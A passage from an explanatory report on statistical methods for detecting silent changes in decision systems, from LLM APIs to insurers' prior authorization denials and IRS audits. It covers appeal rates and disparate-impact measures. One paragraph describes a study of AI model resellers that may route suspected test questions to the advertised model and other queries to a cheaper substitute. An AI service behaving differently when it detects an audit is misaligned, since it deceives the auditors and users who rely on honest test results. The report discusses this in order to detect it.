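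Free text is harder to compare than approvals and denials, because an unchanged model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this with a two-sample test:

1. Collect several answers to each question from a reference, such as the same API at an earlier date, and from the API today.
2. Score the similarity of two answers to the same question by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
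3. Add the average similarity within the old answers to the average within the new ones, and subtract twice the average similarity between old and new.
4. Shuffle the old and new labels many times and recalculate. If few shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

A version of the test that compared word fragments instead of characters detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, using about ten answers per question. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from the published originals. Some services' answers differed from the original's as much as those of an entirely different model would have. Most of these audits cost well under a dollar.

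A detected difference may not be important. On programming questions, the measured distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so *API-TAIL* (2026) tests against a range of legitimate set-ups instead of a single reference. Similarly, an insurer that reformats its software's inputs might alter a few borderline scores without intending to change who gets care.

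More recent methods are cheap enough to run continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of additional training from the probabilities that some APIs report with their answers. For APIs that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for questions where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. They asked many short questions three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and kept those that got more than one answer.

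Such near-ties are extremely sensitive to change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the randomness goes to zero, a small change to the model becomes ever easier to detect from a question whose top answers are tied, but almost impossible to detect from one with a clear favourite. They monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one model to another on 29 January.

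The result has a counterpart in insurance. If EviCore raised its threshold for automatic approval from 75% to 95%, test requests with an estimated 85% chance of approval would go to human review instead of being approved automatically. Requests at 50% would still go to review, and requests at 99% would still be approved automatically. A tester who wants to detect a shift should therefore choose borderline cases, but measuring how many real patients it affects requires a representative sample, because borderline cases alone would greatly exaggerate the number.

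### Why outsiders can rarely resend claims

Anyone can pay to send a language model thousands of questions, but a prior authorization request needs an enrolled patient, a doctor's order and medical records, and inventing them could amount to fraud. Resubmitting a real patient's request is also a flawed test, because the insurer has the first decision on file and the patient's condition may have changed. Meanwhile, the patient is waiting for care. Repeating a case is impossible in immigration detention, because ICE can't arrest the same person twice under identical circumstances.

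An organisation that recognises test cases can also treat them differently. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers resellers of AI models that might send suspected test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. It combines evidence across questions so that the test remains sensitive even when only a few of them reveal the substitution. An insurer could spot test requests more easily by checking each patient against its membership records.

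An outsider can sometimes run the comparison without submitting anything, by scoring the same past cases under two versions of a tool's scoring rules, such as those that Evans and Koulish obtained from ICE. Any difference in the scores is then due to the rules. Because this tests only the software, it would miss a change in what staff do, such as the New York overrides of early 2017.

A regulator with legal powers could have an insurer run a sealed set of old requests through its current software every quarter. To test the staff too, the regulator would need to mix disguised copies of old requests into reviewers' ordinary work. It would also need to add requests for new treatments regularly, because otherwise the insurer could tighten its rules for those treatments without changing any test result.

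## Changes in the gap between groups

An outsider who cannot resend old cases or compare the insurer with a similar one can still compare two groups of people whose cases pass through the same system. If hospitals everywhere send weaker requests, denials will probably rise in both groups. A new decision rule often affects one group more, because the groups differ in the features the rule uses. A change in the gap between their denial rates is therefore a possible sign of a silent policy shift.

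Most statistics for measuring such gaps come from discrimination law. In the US, a practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group, such as a racial group, more than another, even if it doesn't mention race and nobody intended the harm.

### Four measures of one gap

Let a be the denial rate of the group with fewer denials and b that of the other group. The groups have nₐ and n_b requests, and p is the denial rate for both groups together.

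adverse impact ratio = (1 − b) / (1 − a)

difference in rates = b − a

odds ratio = [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

number of standard deviations = (b − a) / √(p(1 − p)(1/nₐ + 1/n_b))

The adverse impact ratio compares the approval rates of two groups. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The two-standard-deviation test measures the gap in standard deviations, and a result above about 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test goes back to a 1977 Supreme Court decision on the selection of grand jurors.

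Suppose an insurer receives 200 requests from each of two groups. It denies 5% of requests from the first group and 10% from the second. After a rule change, it denies 20% and 40%, respectively.

| Statistic | Old rule (5% and 10%) | New rule (20% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of denial rates | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Difference in rates | 5 points | 20 points |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 2.7 |
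| Standard deviations | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The insurer could truthfully say that the second group is twice as likely to be denied as the first, just as it was before the change, while a critic could point out that the insurer now fails the four-fifths rule. If the new rates were 20% and 30% instead, the ratio of denial rates would fall to 1.5 and the odds ratio to 1.7, but the difference in rates would double to 10 points.

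An analyst should therefore choose the statistic before seeing the data. For denied care, the difference in rates has the advantage that it expresses the gap as a number of patients. In the table, the second group has 5 more denials per 100 requests than the first under the old rule and 20 more under the new one.

The two legal thresholds also have limitations. The adverse impact ratio cannot fall below 0.8 until the insurer denies more than 20% of the second group's requests, so the four-fifths rule is little use where denials are rare. The two-standard-deviation test depends heavily on the number of cases. With 10,000 requests per group, even denial rates of 5% and 6% are 3.1 standard deviations apart.

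### How a gap changes over time

In the earlier example, the system denied 5% of routine requests and 50% of costly ones. Suppose costly requests make up 10% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's. The groups' denial rates are then 9.5% and 14%. If the system begins to deny 95% of costly requests, the rates rise to 14% and 23%. The gap doubles from 4.5 points to 9, even though the rule does not use group membership.

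Tracking the difference in rates is a form of difference-in-differences that uses one group as the comparison for the other. A policy shift that adds the same number of percentage points to both groups' rates therefore leaves the gap unchanged.

Gaps are also noisier than overall rates. When two groups are the same size, detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an equal change in the overall rate. If one group makes up only 5% of cases, it takes about 21 times as many. Monitoring gaps is therefore most useful for detecting shifts that affect one group strongly.

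A gap can also open when the rule has not changed. Suppose costly requests at first make up 10% of cases in both groups, so both have a denial rate of 9.5%. If the second group's share then grows to 20%, its denial rate rises to 14% and a gap of 4.5 points appears. Case-mix adjustment removes this gap, but adjusting for a feature that should not affect the decision can hide a real disparity.

### Outcome tests

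A benchmark test compares groups' approval rates after adjusting for differences between applicants. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of comparing Black and white loan applicants with the same credit score, income and savings. The comparison can mislead if the lender also used information that the analyst lacks.

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed a way around this problem, now called the outcome test. It compares the success of decisions instead of their frequency. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. If police find drugs or weapons in a smaller share of their searches of Black drivers than of white drivers, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

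The outcome test can also fail. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which officers search every driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, regardless of race. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches of white drivers therefore succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%, so the outcome test would wrongly indicate discrimination against Black drivers.

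This problem is called infra-marginality. Only the people near the threshold reveal where it lies, but a success rate averages over everyone above it. The problem can also affect comparisons over time. If the more suspicious drivers in one group went from a 75% chance of carrying contraband to 50%, the success rate of searches would fall by a third even though the rule hadn't changed. The share of New York police stops that led to an arrest, which Ferreira and colleagues used to support their change points, has the same weakness.

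The same difficulty arises with health data. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) considers whether the share of tests that come back positive reveals which racial groups have to be sicker to get tested. Infection rates were much higher among Black Americans, so this share could differ between races even if doctors used the same standard to decide whom to test.

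### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the threshold itself. Their model of a traffic stop has three steps:

1. The officer judges the driver's chance p of carrying contraband. These chances follow a bell-like or skewed curve (a beta distribution) that depends on the driver's race and the police department.
2. The officer searches the car if p is at or above a threshold t, which may differ by race and department.
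3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The share of drivers searched is the area under the curve above t, and the success rate is the average of p among those drivers. The analyst observes these two rates for each race in each department but has to estimate three quantities: the curve's mean, its spread and the threshold t.

Search rates and success rates are not enough on their own to show which group faces discrimination. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, officers search 71% of red drivers with a 39% success rate, and 64% of blue drivers with a 44% success rate. These figures fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be discrimination against red drivers, but they also fit thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would be discrimination against blue drivers. The benchmark test and the outcome test would both indicate discrimination against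 red drivers in either case, so their agreement does not prove it.

Simoiu and colleagues solve this by assuming that each curve's mean and spread combine a race effect and a department effect. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this assumption reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

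| Drivers | Share of stopped drivers searched | Success rate of searches | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For Black drivers, the benchmark and outcome tests disagreed in 42 of the 100 departments. In Raleigh, for example, police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, since it gave a threshold of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers.

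A plausible reason is that Black drivers in Raleigh more often had contraband in plain view. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches usually succeed, so they raise the average success rate, but they provide no evidence about the threshold in doubtful cases.

The estimates were stable when the thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. They would be wrong if a factor other than race changed the threshold and was more common for one race, for example if officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that few practitioners have the statistical training to run the test.

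An analyst could fit the model to data from before and after a suspected policy shift to distinguish a change in the threshold from a change in the population. But the model requires a success or failure for every search, and an insurer's files rarely establish whether a denied patient needed the care. A regulator would need independent reviewers to judge a sample of denials before using the test on them.

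### Inferring race from names and addresses

All these comparisons require the analyst to know who belongs to which group. When an organisation does not record race, analysts often estimate it from name and address with Bayes' rule:

P(group | name, address) ∝ P(group | name) × P(address | group)

The formula assumes that, within a group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there then has an 80% chance of being Black.

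Errors in estimating which group people belong to usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer denies 20% of requests from Black patients and 10% from others, the two groups are equal in size, and each patient's estimated chance of being Black is either 80% or 20%. The denial rate is then 18% among patients with the higher estimate and 12% among the rest. If the analyst assigns each patient to the more probable group, the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. If the analyst counts each patient partly in both groups, in proportion to the probabilities, the measured gap is 3.6 points.

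A regression of denials on the estimated probabilities gives a gap of (18 − 12) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 10 points, which is correct in this example. But if the insurer also denies more requests from people of every race in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the regression overstates the gap. When one method understates the gap and another overstates it, the true gap lies between the two estimates, and the analyst can report them as a range.

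The main danger in detecting a shift is that the accuracy of the race estimates may change over time. If better census data changed the probabilities in the example from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, the proportional method would find a gap of 6.4 points instead of 3.6, even if the insurer's decisions stayed the same. An analyst should therefore check whether the estimates are equally accurate in both periods, ideally against a sample of people whose race is known.

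### Tax audits of Black Americans

The best-known disparity found in this way is in audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not ask taxpayers for their race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not consider race when selecting whom to audit. They reported a range because they used partial identification to allow for errors in inferred race.

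Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* describes a study of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. The researchers inferred taxpayers' race from first name, last name and census block group, then checked the predictions against North Carolina voter records, which list the race people stated when registering.

The choice of statistic matters greatly for IRS audits because they are rare. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reports a gap in audit rates of between 0.81 and 1.24 percentage points. With "no audit" as the favourable outcome, these figures imply an adverse impact ratio of about 0.99, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the disparity, even though one group was at least 2.9 times as likely to be audited as the other.

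Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but accounted for 43% of the audits, according to The Washington Times (2023). The IRS therefore audited Black claimants at about 2.8 times the rate of other claimants, so differences in who claims the credit cannot explain the whole gap.

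In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's initial research supported the finding. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people claiming this and certain other credits. If the IRS halved these audits but selected claimants as before, the gap in percentage points would halve while the ratio stayed at 2.8. An analyst would therefore need to track the ratio among claimants to find out whether the selection rule had changed.

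### Nursing-home residents and skilled nursing

HHS OIG found that in June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The overall denial rate was 12%, so residents must have made up only about 3% of requests, and even a large change in their denial rate would barely affect the overall rate.

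Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) singled out naviHealth in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare. NaviHealth had denied nursing-home residents admission to skilled nursing more than three times as often as other enrollees. Its denial rate for residents was also nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers.

Insurers gave two medical explanations for the general gap, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). Some said that residents could return to their nursing home and receive occasional skilled nursing or outpatient therapy there. Others said that some residents, such as those with severe cognitive impairment, could not participate meaningfully in daily therapy. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, suggests that insurers probably prefer the first option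 because a skilled nursing stay costs them more.

For-profit insurers denied 13% of skilled nursing requests, and non-profit insurers denied 8%. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* quotes the inspector general's office as saying that financial incentives may partly explain the higher rates at some insurers.

Residents' poor health could explain why every insurer denies them more often, but not why naviHealth denies them more often than others do, unless its residents are unusually ill. However, naviHealth was stricter with everyone. It processed half of all skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, while the denial rate for the other half was about 10%. Its overall rate was about 40% higher, not far below the nearly 50% difference for residents.

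NaviHealth appears especially hard on residents when the gap is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. By a rough calculation, if naviHealth also handled half of the residents' requests, it denied about 48% of them, compared with 32% elsewhere. For other enrollees, the rates would be about 13% and 9%. The residents' rate would then be between 3 and 4 times the other enrollees' rate both at naviHealth and elsewhere, but the gap would be about 35 percentage points at naviHealth and 23 elsewhere.

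These figures cover one month, so they are not evidence of a policy shift. LeadingAge asked for the analysis because its members reported more and more denials for long-term residents. The same breakdown for an earlier year would test that claim. HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators assess the reasons for the gap, but the administrators neither accepted nor rejected it.

### Auditing by betting

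A regulator who checks a gap every month faces the same problem of repeated testing as one who monitors an overall rate. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve it with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the two groups' rates differ. At each step, the gambler sees one decision from each group. With Y = 1 for a denial and Y = 0 for an approval:

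new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y₂ − Y₁)]

The stake λ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier decisions. If λ is 0.4, the gambler's wealth grows by 40% when only the second group's request is denied, shrinks by 40% when only the first group's is denied, and otherwise stays the same. If the groups have equal denial rates, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The regulator can therefore check after every decision and raise an alarm if the wealth reaches $20.

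For a gap Δ and a false-alarm limit α, Chugg and colleagues prove that the average number of steps before an alarm is at most a constant times (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)). Halving the gap slightly more than quadruples this bound. In the worked example, a gambler who knew the best stake would typically need about 330 pairs of decisions to detect the gap between 5% and 10%, and about 65 to detect the gap between 20% and 40%. A gambler who had to learn the stake would need more pairs.

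This basic test detects any gap, even one that has existed for years. To look for a change, a regulator can use the paper's version with a tolerance, which raises an alarm only if the gap exceeds a set size. In this version, two gamblers split the starting dollar and bet on opposite directions. With a tolerance of 5 points, the old gap in the example would be allowed, and the new one would take about 140 pairs to detect with the best stake.

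Chugg and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which ordinary prediction models treated groups unequally:

| Data | Groups compared | Gap in average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default | With and without university education | 3.4 points |
| US census | With and without eyesight problems | 9 points |
| Health insurance (synthetic) | Men and women | about 6 points |

Permutation tests estimate how large a gap chance could produce by shuffling the group labels. In a comparison with betting, these tests raised far too many false alarms when repeated on successive batches without correction. With a correction for repetition, they were slower than betting.

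A further test on the census data used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then switched to the unfair one. Every method took longer to detect the unfairness, but betting still detected it sooner than the corrected permutation tests and stayed within its limit on false alarms. Detecting a gap of the same size in yes/no decisions, with rates of 30% and 39%, would take about 340 pairs with the best stake if the gap were present from the start.

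A long fair period can make detection slower because the gambler does not start over when the rule changes. The paper's proof allows for an average delay as long as the fair period before the change. CUSUM and e-detectors avoid this problem.

The experiments also used a definition of fairness that is hard to apply to insurers. "Equality of opportunity" compares only people with the same true outcome, such as borrowers who defaulted. For insurers, this requires a reliable judgement of which patients needed care. A regulator without one could use the method to compare denial rates within strata. The method can handle files that overrepresent some regions if the auditor knows how to weight them, but detection then takes longer.

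*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops similar tests for auditors who receive either final decisions or more detailed outputs. It treats audits of the detailed outputs as substitutes for a test of the decisions, but not as exact equivalents. For example, an insurer's software could give two groups the same average score while more people in one group fall below the cut-off.

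### Disparate impact in US law

By late 2026, federal agencies had largely stopped using disparate impact as grounds for enforcement, but it remained in employment law and in some states. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact test from its Title VI rules without first inviting public comment, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, and the health and education departments did so in July.

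Private parties cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so these changes remove the main way to enforce the law against it. The HHS rule matters most for medical care, but HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional. For this reason, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) advises organisations that receive federal funds to keep monitoring the effects of their programmes. Title VI does not cover discrimination based on living in a nursing home, so the gap at naviHealth would not by itself have been grounds for a case under the old rules either.

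The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the same act and allowed workers to sue. The Justice Department's 2025 rule did not change this or state laws, and a growing number of states have laws or regulations on disparate impact caused by AI (McGuireWoods, 2025). But in June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

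The legal opinion would also make cases harder to win. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that it would require plaintiffs to show that the practice they challenge, rather than outside factors or other practices, caused the disparity. A large gap in outcomes would not meet that standard on its own. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that the gap widened when the organisation changed its rule and that case mix does not explain the widening.

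## Appeals, independent re-review and review times

A denial rate does not show whether the denied requests deserved approval. Appeals and independent re-reviews add a second opinion on individual cases, as supervisors' overrides did for ICE's risk tool. They can help distinguish a stricter rule from weaker requests, because a second reviewer should find more merit in requests that were denied only because the rule became stricter.

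### What a stricter rule does to the overturn rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or an outside reviewer reverses. When an insurer tightens its rule, it starts denying requests it used to approve. These requests are generally stronger than the ones it already denied, so appeals of them should succeed more often and the overturn rate should rise. If weaker requests arrive under an unchanged rule, most appeals of the added denials should fail and the rate should drop.

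Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, and 20 of the 100 would win on appeal. Patients appeal half of the denials that would win and a tenth of the others. In the second row of the table, the insurer receives another 100 requests that have no chance of approval, even on appeal. In the third row, the insurer denies 100 more of the original requests, and 60 of these would win on appeal.

| Situation | Denials | Denials that would win | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
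|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 100 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Weaker requests, same rule | 200 | 20 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Same requests, stricter rule | 200 | 80 | 52 | 40 | 77% |

The number of denials doubles in both the second and third rows, but the overturn rate moves in opposite directions.

### Who appeals and who decides the appeal

The example assumes that patients' appeal habits stay the same. With w for the share of denials that would win, a₁ for the appeal rate among those and a₂ for the appeal rate among the rest:

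overturn rate = w·a₁ / (w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂)

Only w depends on which requests the insurer denies. Under the old rule, if patients with hopeless cases became discouraged and appealed one in 40 denials instead of one in 10, the overturn rate would rise from 56% to 83%, which is higher than the rate under the stricter rule. If hospitals instead hired staff to appeal every denial, the rate would fall to 20%.

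The overturn rate is also a kind of outcome test, so it shares the problem of infra-marginality. If doctors stop sending hopeless requests, the requests that are still denied have more merit on average, and the overturn rate rises even though the rule hasn't changed. The number of successful appeals per 1,000 members is steadier because hopeless appeals don't affect it. It still changes when patients with good cases appeal more or less often.

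The appeal stage can change too. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer decides the first appeal, and an independent reviewer hears the case if the insurer upholds its denial. KFF points out that a loss at the independent stage lowers a plan's star rating, its public quality score, so an insurer may prefer to overturn its own denial first, which costs little if few patients appeal. An insurer that became more worried about its star rating would overturn more denials on appeal without changing its initial decisions.

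An insurer can also tighten both stages at once. If appeal reviewers in the example upheld half of the denials they would once have reversed, the stricter rule would lead to 20 successful appeals out of 52. The overturn rate would fall from the original 56% to 38%, even though patients would be far worse off.

### Skilled nursing denials in June 2024

In HHS OIG's June 2026 study of skilled nursing requests, the 19 insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. For denials by the contractor naviHealth, the overturn rate was 97%.

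Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a blog repost of a MedPage Today article, gives the full report's counts. The insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests. They received 2,445 appeals and overturned 2,313 of those denials. UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, received 42% of the appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7% of them.

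The inspector general's office attributed the high overall overturn rate mostly to UnitedHealth, which received about 1,030 appeals and rejected about three. That leaves about 1,420 appeals to the other 18 insurers, whose overturn rate was also very high, at about 1,290 appeals or 91%. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials as often as other reviewers' denials, the overturn rate for the other reviewers' denials was a little over 90%. The 97% rate for naviHealth's denials is therefore weak evidence that its initial reviews were unusually poor.

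HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and it was also concerned about the denials nobody appealed. Missing documentation could explain some of the reversals, and AHIP says the figures ignore it. If a hospital supplied a missing page on appeal, the insurer may have been right both to deny the first request and to approve the second. The patient would still have waited, and KFF puts the average delay after an initial denial of post-acute care at five to six days.

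The same insurers overturned only 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care. Missing pages and star ratings matter for those facilities too, so neither alone explains why the rate was higher for skilled nursing. Cost may be part of the reason. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, compared with $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term acute care, so overturning a denial costs insurers the least for skilled nursing.

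Overturn rates also varied greatly within a single company. CVS overturned 10% of appealed denials for long-term acute care but, according to Becker's, more than 80% for inpatient rehabilitation. The low overturn rate for long-term acute care, where CVS also had a high denial rate, could mean that the denials were sound or that the appeal reviewers were as strict as the initial ones.

Even monthly overturn rates would do little to help detect a stricter rule at UnitedHealth, because its rate of 99.7% has almost no room to rise. The number of successful appeals per 100 requests could still increase. In June 2024 it was about 2.5 at UnitedHealth and 1.9 at the other insurers.

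Later figures may not be comparable either. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents the plans, says insurers have since eliminated more than 15% of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage. If they mostly dropped the requirement for care they nearly always approved, the denial rate would rise even if they applied the same criteria to the remaining requests.

### How many denials were wrong?

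The appeal figures put limits on the share of all skilled nursing denials that were wrong. Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. The lowest possible share assumes that none of the 11,055 unappealed denials was wrong, and the highest assumes that all of them were:

lowest share = 2,313 / 13,500 = 17%

highest share = (2,313 + 11,055) / 13,500 = 99%

The range is 82 points wide because patients did not appeal 82% of the denials. The upper limit falls only to 95% if we assume that unappealed denials were wrong no more often than appealed ones. That assumption may be reasonable, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

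The table repeats the calculation for other types of care. The figures for all services come from AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Type of care | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong | Highest if unappealed denials were no worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% | 95% |
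| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% | 43% |
| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% | 36% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% | 81% |

The overturn rate for skilled nursing is more than twice that for inpatient rehabilitation, but the lower limits are only four points apart. The data do not establish that skilled nursing denials were wrong more often. A low appeal rate is therefore a reason for concern in itself. HHS OIG (2018) recommended closer oversight of Medicare Advantage contracts with extremely high overturn rates or low appeal rates.

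The limits depend on treating the appeal decision as correct. The true share could be below 17% if insurers reversed some sound denials to avoid an outside review, or above 99% if they upheld some bad ones.

Independently reviewing a small random sample of the unappealed denials would narrow the range far more than adding another assumption. If reviewers examined 100 of them and found 20 wrong, the estimated share of all denials that were wrong would be about 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 27% to 40%.

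### Re-reviewing a random sample

An earlier study by the HHS inspector general's office, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (April 2022), drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records for some cases. Because the sample came from all denials, it didn't depend on who had appealed.

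The reviewers estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for the care. The estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points if we treat the cases as a simple random sample. According to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*, the 13% corresponds to 1,631 of nearly 12,300 denials that week, or almost 85,000 a year at the same rate.

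The review also identified reasons for the errors, which an overturn rate doesn't show. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had said the documentation was insufficient when the reviewers found enough in the existing records. The documentation finding weakens AHIP's explanation for the 2024 denials, although it comes from a different year and a wider range of services. The finding about clinical criteria is less clear-cut, because Medicare's guidance at the time did not settle whether insurers could add their own.

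AHIP called the study misleading and stressed that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The reviewers had faulted 33 of 247 denials. The approval rate affects how often patients encounter a wrong denial, but a high rate does not make the denials more likely to be correct.

The overturn rate on appeal is a poor estimate of the share of all denials that are wrong. In 2024, insurers overturned about 81% of the denials that patients appealed. If only 13% of all denials were wrong that year, as in 2019, and these included every overturned denial, then 4% of the unappealed denials were wrong. Either patients and doctors are very good at choosing which denials to appeal, or insurers reverse many denials that an independent reviewer would have upheld.

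### Repeating the review before and after a suspected change

A regulator can look for a policy shift by comparing random samples of denied requests from before and after a suspected change. If the insurer has become stricter, a larger share of the later requests should meet coverage rules. If it has only received weaker requests, that share should stay the same or fall.

However, the reviewers' own standards must stay constant. The regulator should have one team review both samples together, in random order and with the dates removed. The team should apply a single version of the coverage rules. The regulator should also give some files to two reviewers to measure how often they disagree. Where possible, reviewers should see the hospital's full records as well as the insurer's file, because an insurer that changes its request form also changes what the file contains.

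Reviewing only a sample of denials can still mislead. If doctors stop sending requests that have no chance of approval, the share of denials that meet coverage rules rises even though the system's decision rule hasn't changed. Reviewing a sample of approvals as well largely solves this problem. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 requests in each period.

| Result of the review | Before | After |
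|---|---|---|
| Denials that met coverage rules | 13 of 100 | 30 of 150 |
| Approvals that met coverage rules | 855 of 900 | 808 of 850 |
| Denial rate for requests that met the rules | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Denial rate for requests that did not | 66% | 74% |

The reviewers sorted the requests into those that met the rules and those that did not, and the insurer had no control over this grouping. Its denial rate rose in both groups and more than doubled for requests that met the rules. The share of requests that met the rules fell only from 86.8% to 83.8%, so the change in case mix explains little of the increase in wrong denials.

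Requests within each stratum can still differ. Reviewers can test for a policy shift more directly by applying the insurer's earlier criteria to its later requests. Their decisions provide an estimate of how many of these requests the old rule would have denied. With standardisation, this number has to be inferred from recorded features. The re-review works only if the earlier criteria describe what the insurer's staff actually did.

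An audit of written policies cannot replace independent re-review, because an insurer can leave a policy's wording alone and still tell its staff to read it more strictly. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that UnitedHealth's latest review found minor problems in how its insurance arm develops medical policies but did not evaluate how the company applies them.

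### How many files a regulator would need

Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 20% in the share of denials that met coverage rules, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. With equal samples from both periods, the number of files in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.13)² ≈ 437

The total is about 875 files. For a 90% chance of detection, the regulator would need about 590 files per period. Two samples of 250 files, the sample size in the 2022 study, would detect the rise only about 56% of the time. A regulator who used the 247 denials from 2019 as the baseline would need about 960 new files, because a larger second sample cannot remove the uncertainty in the first.

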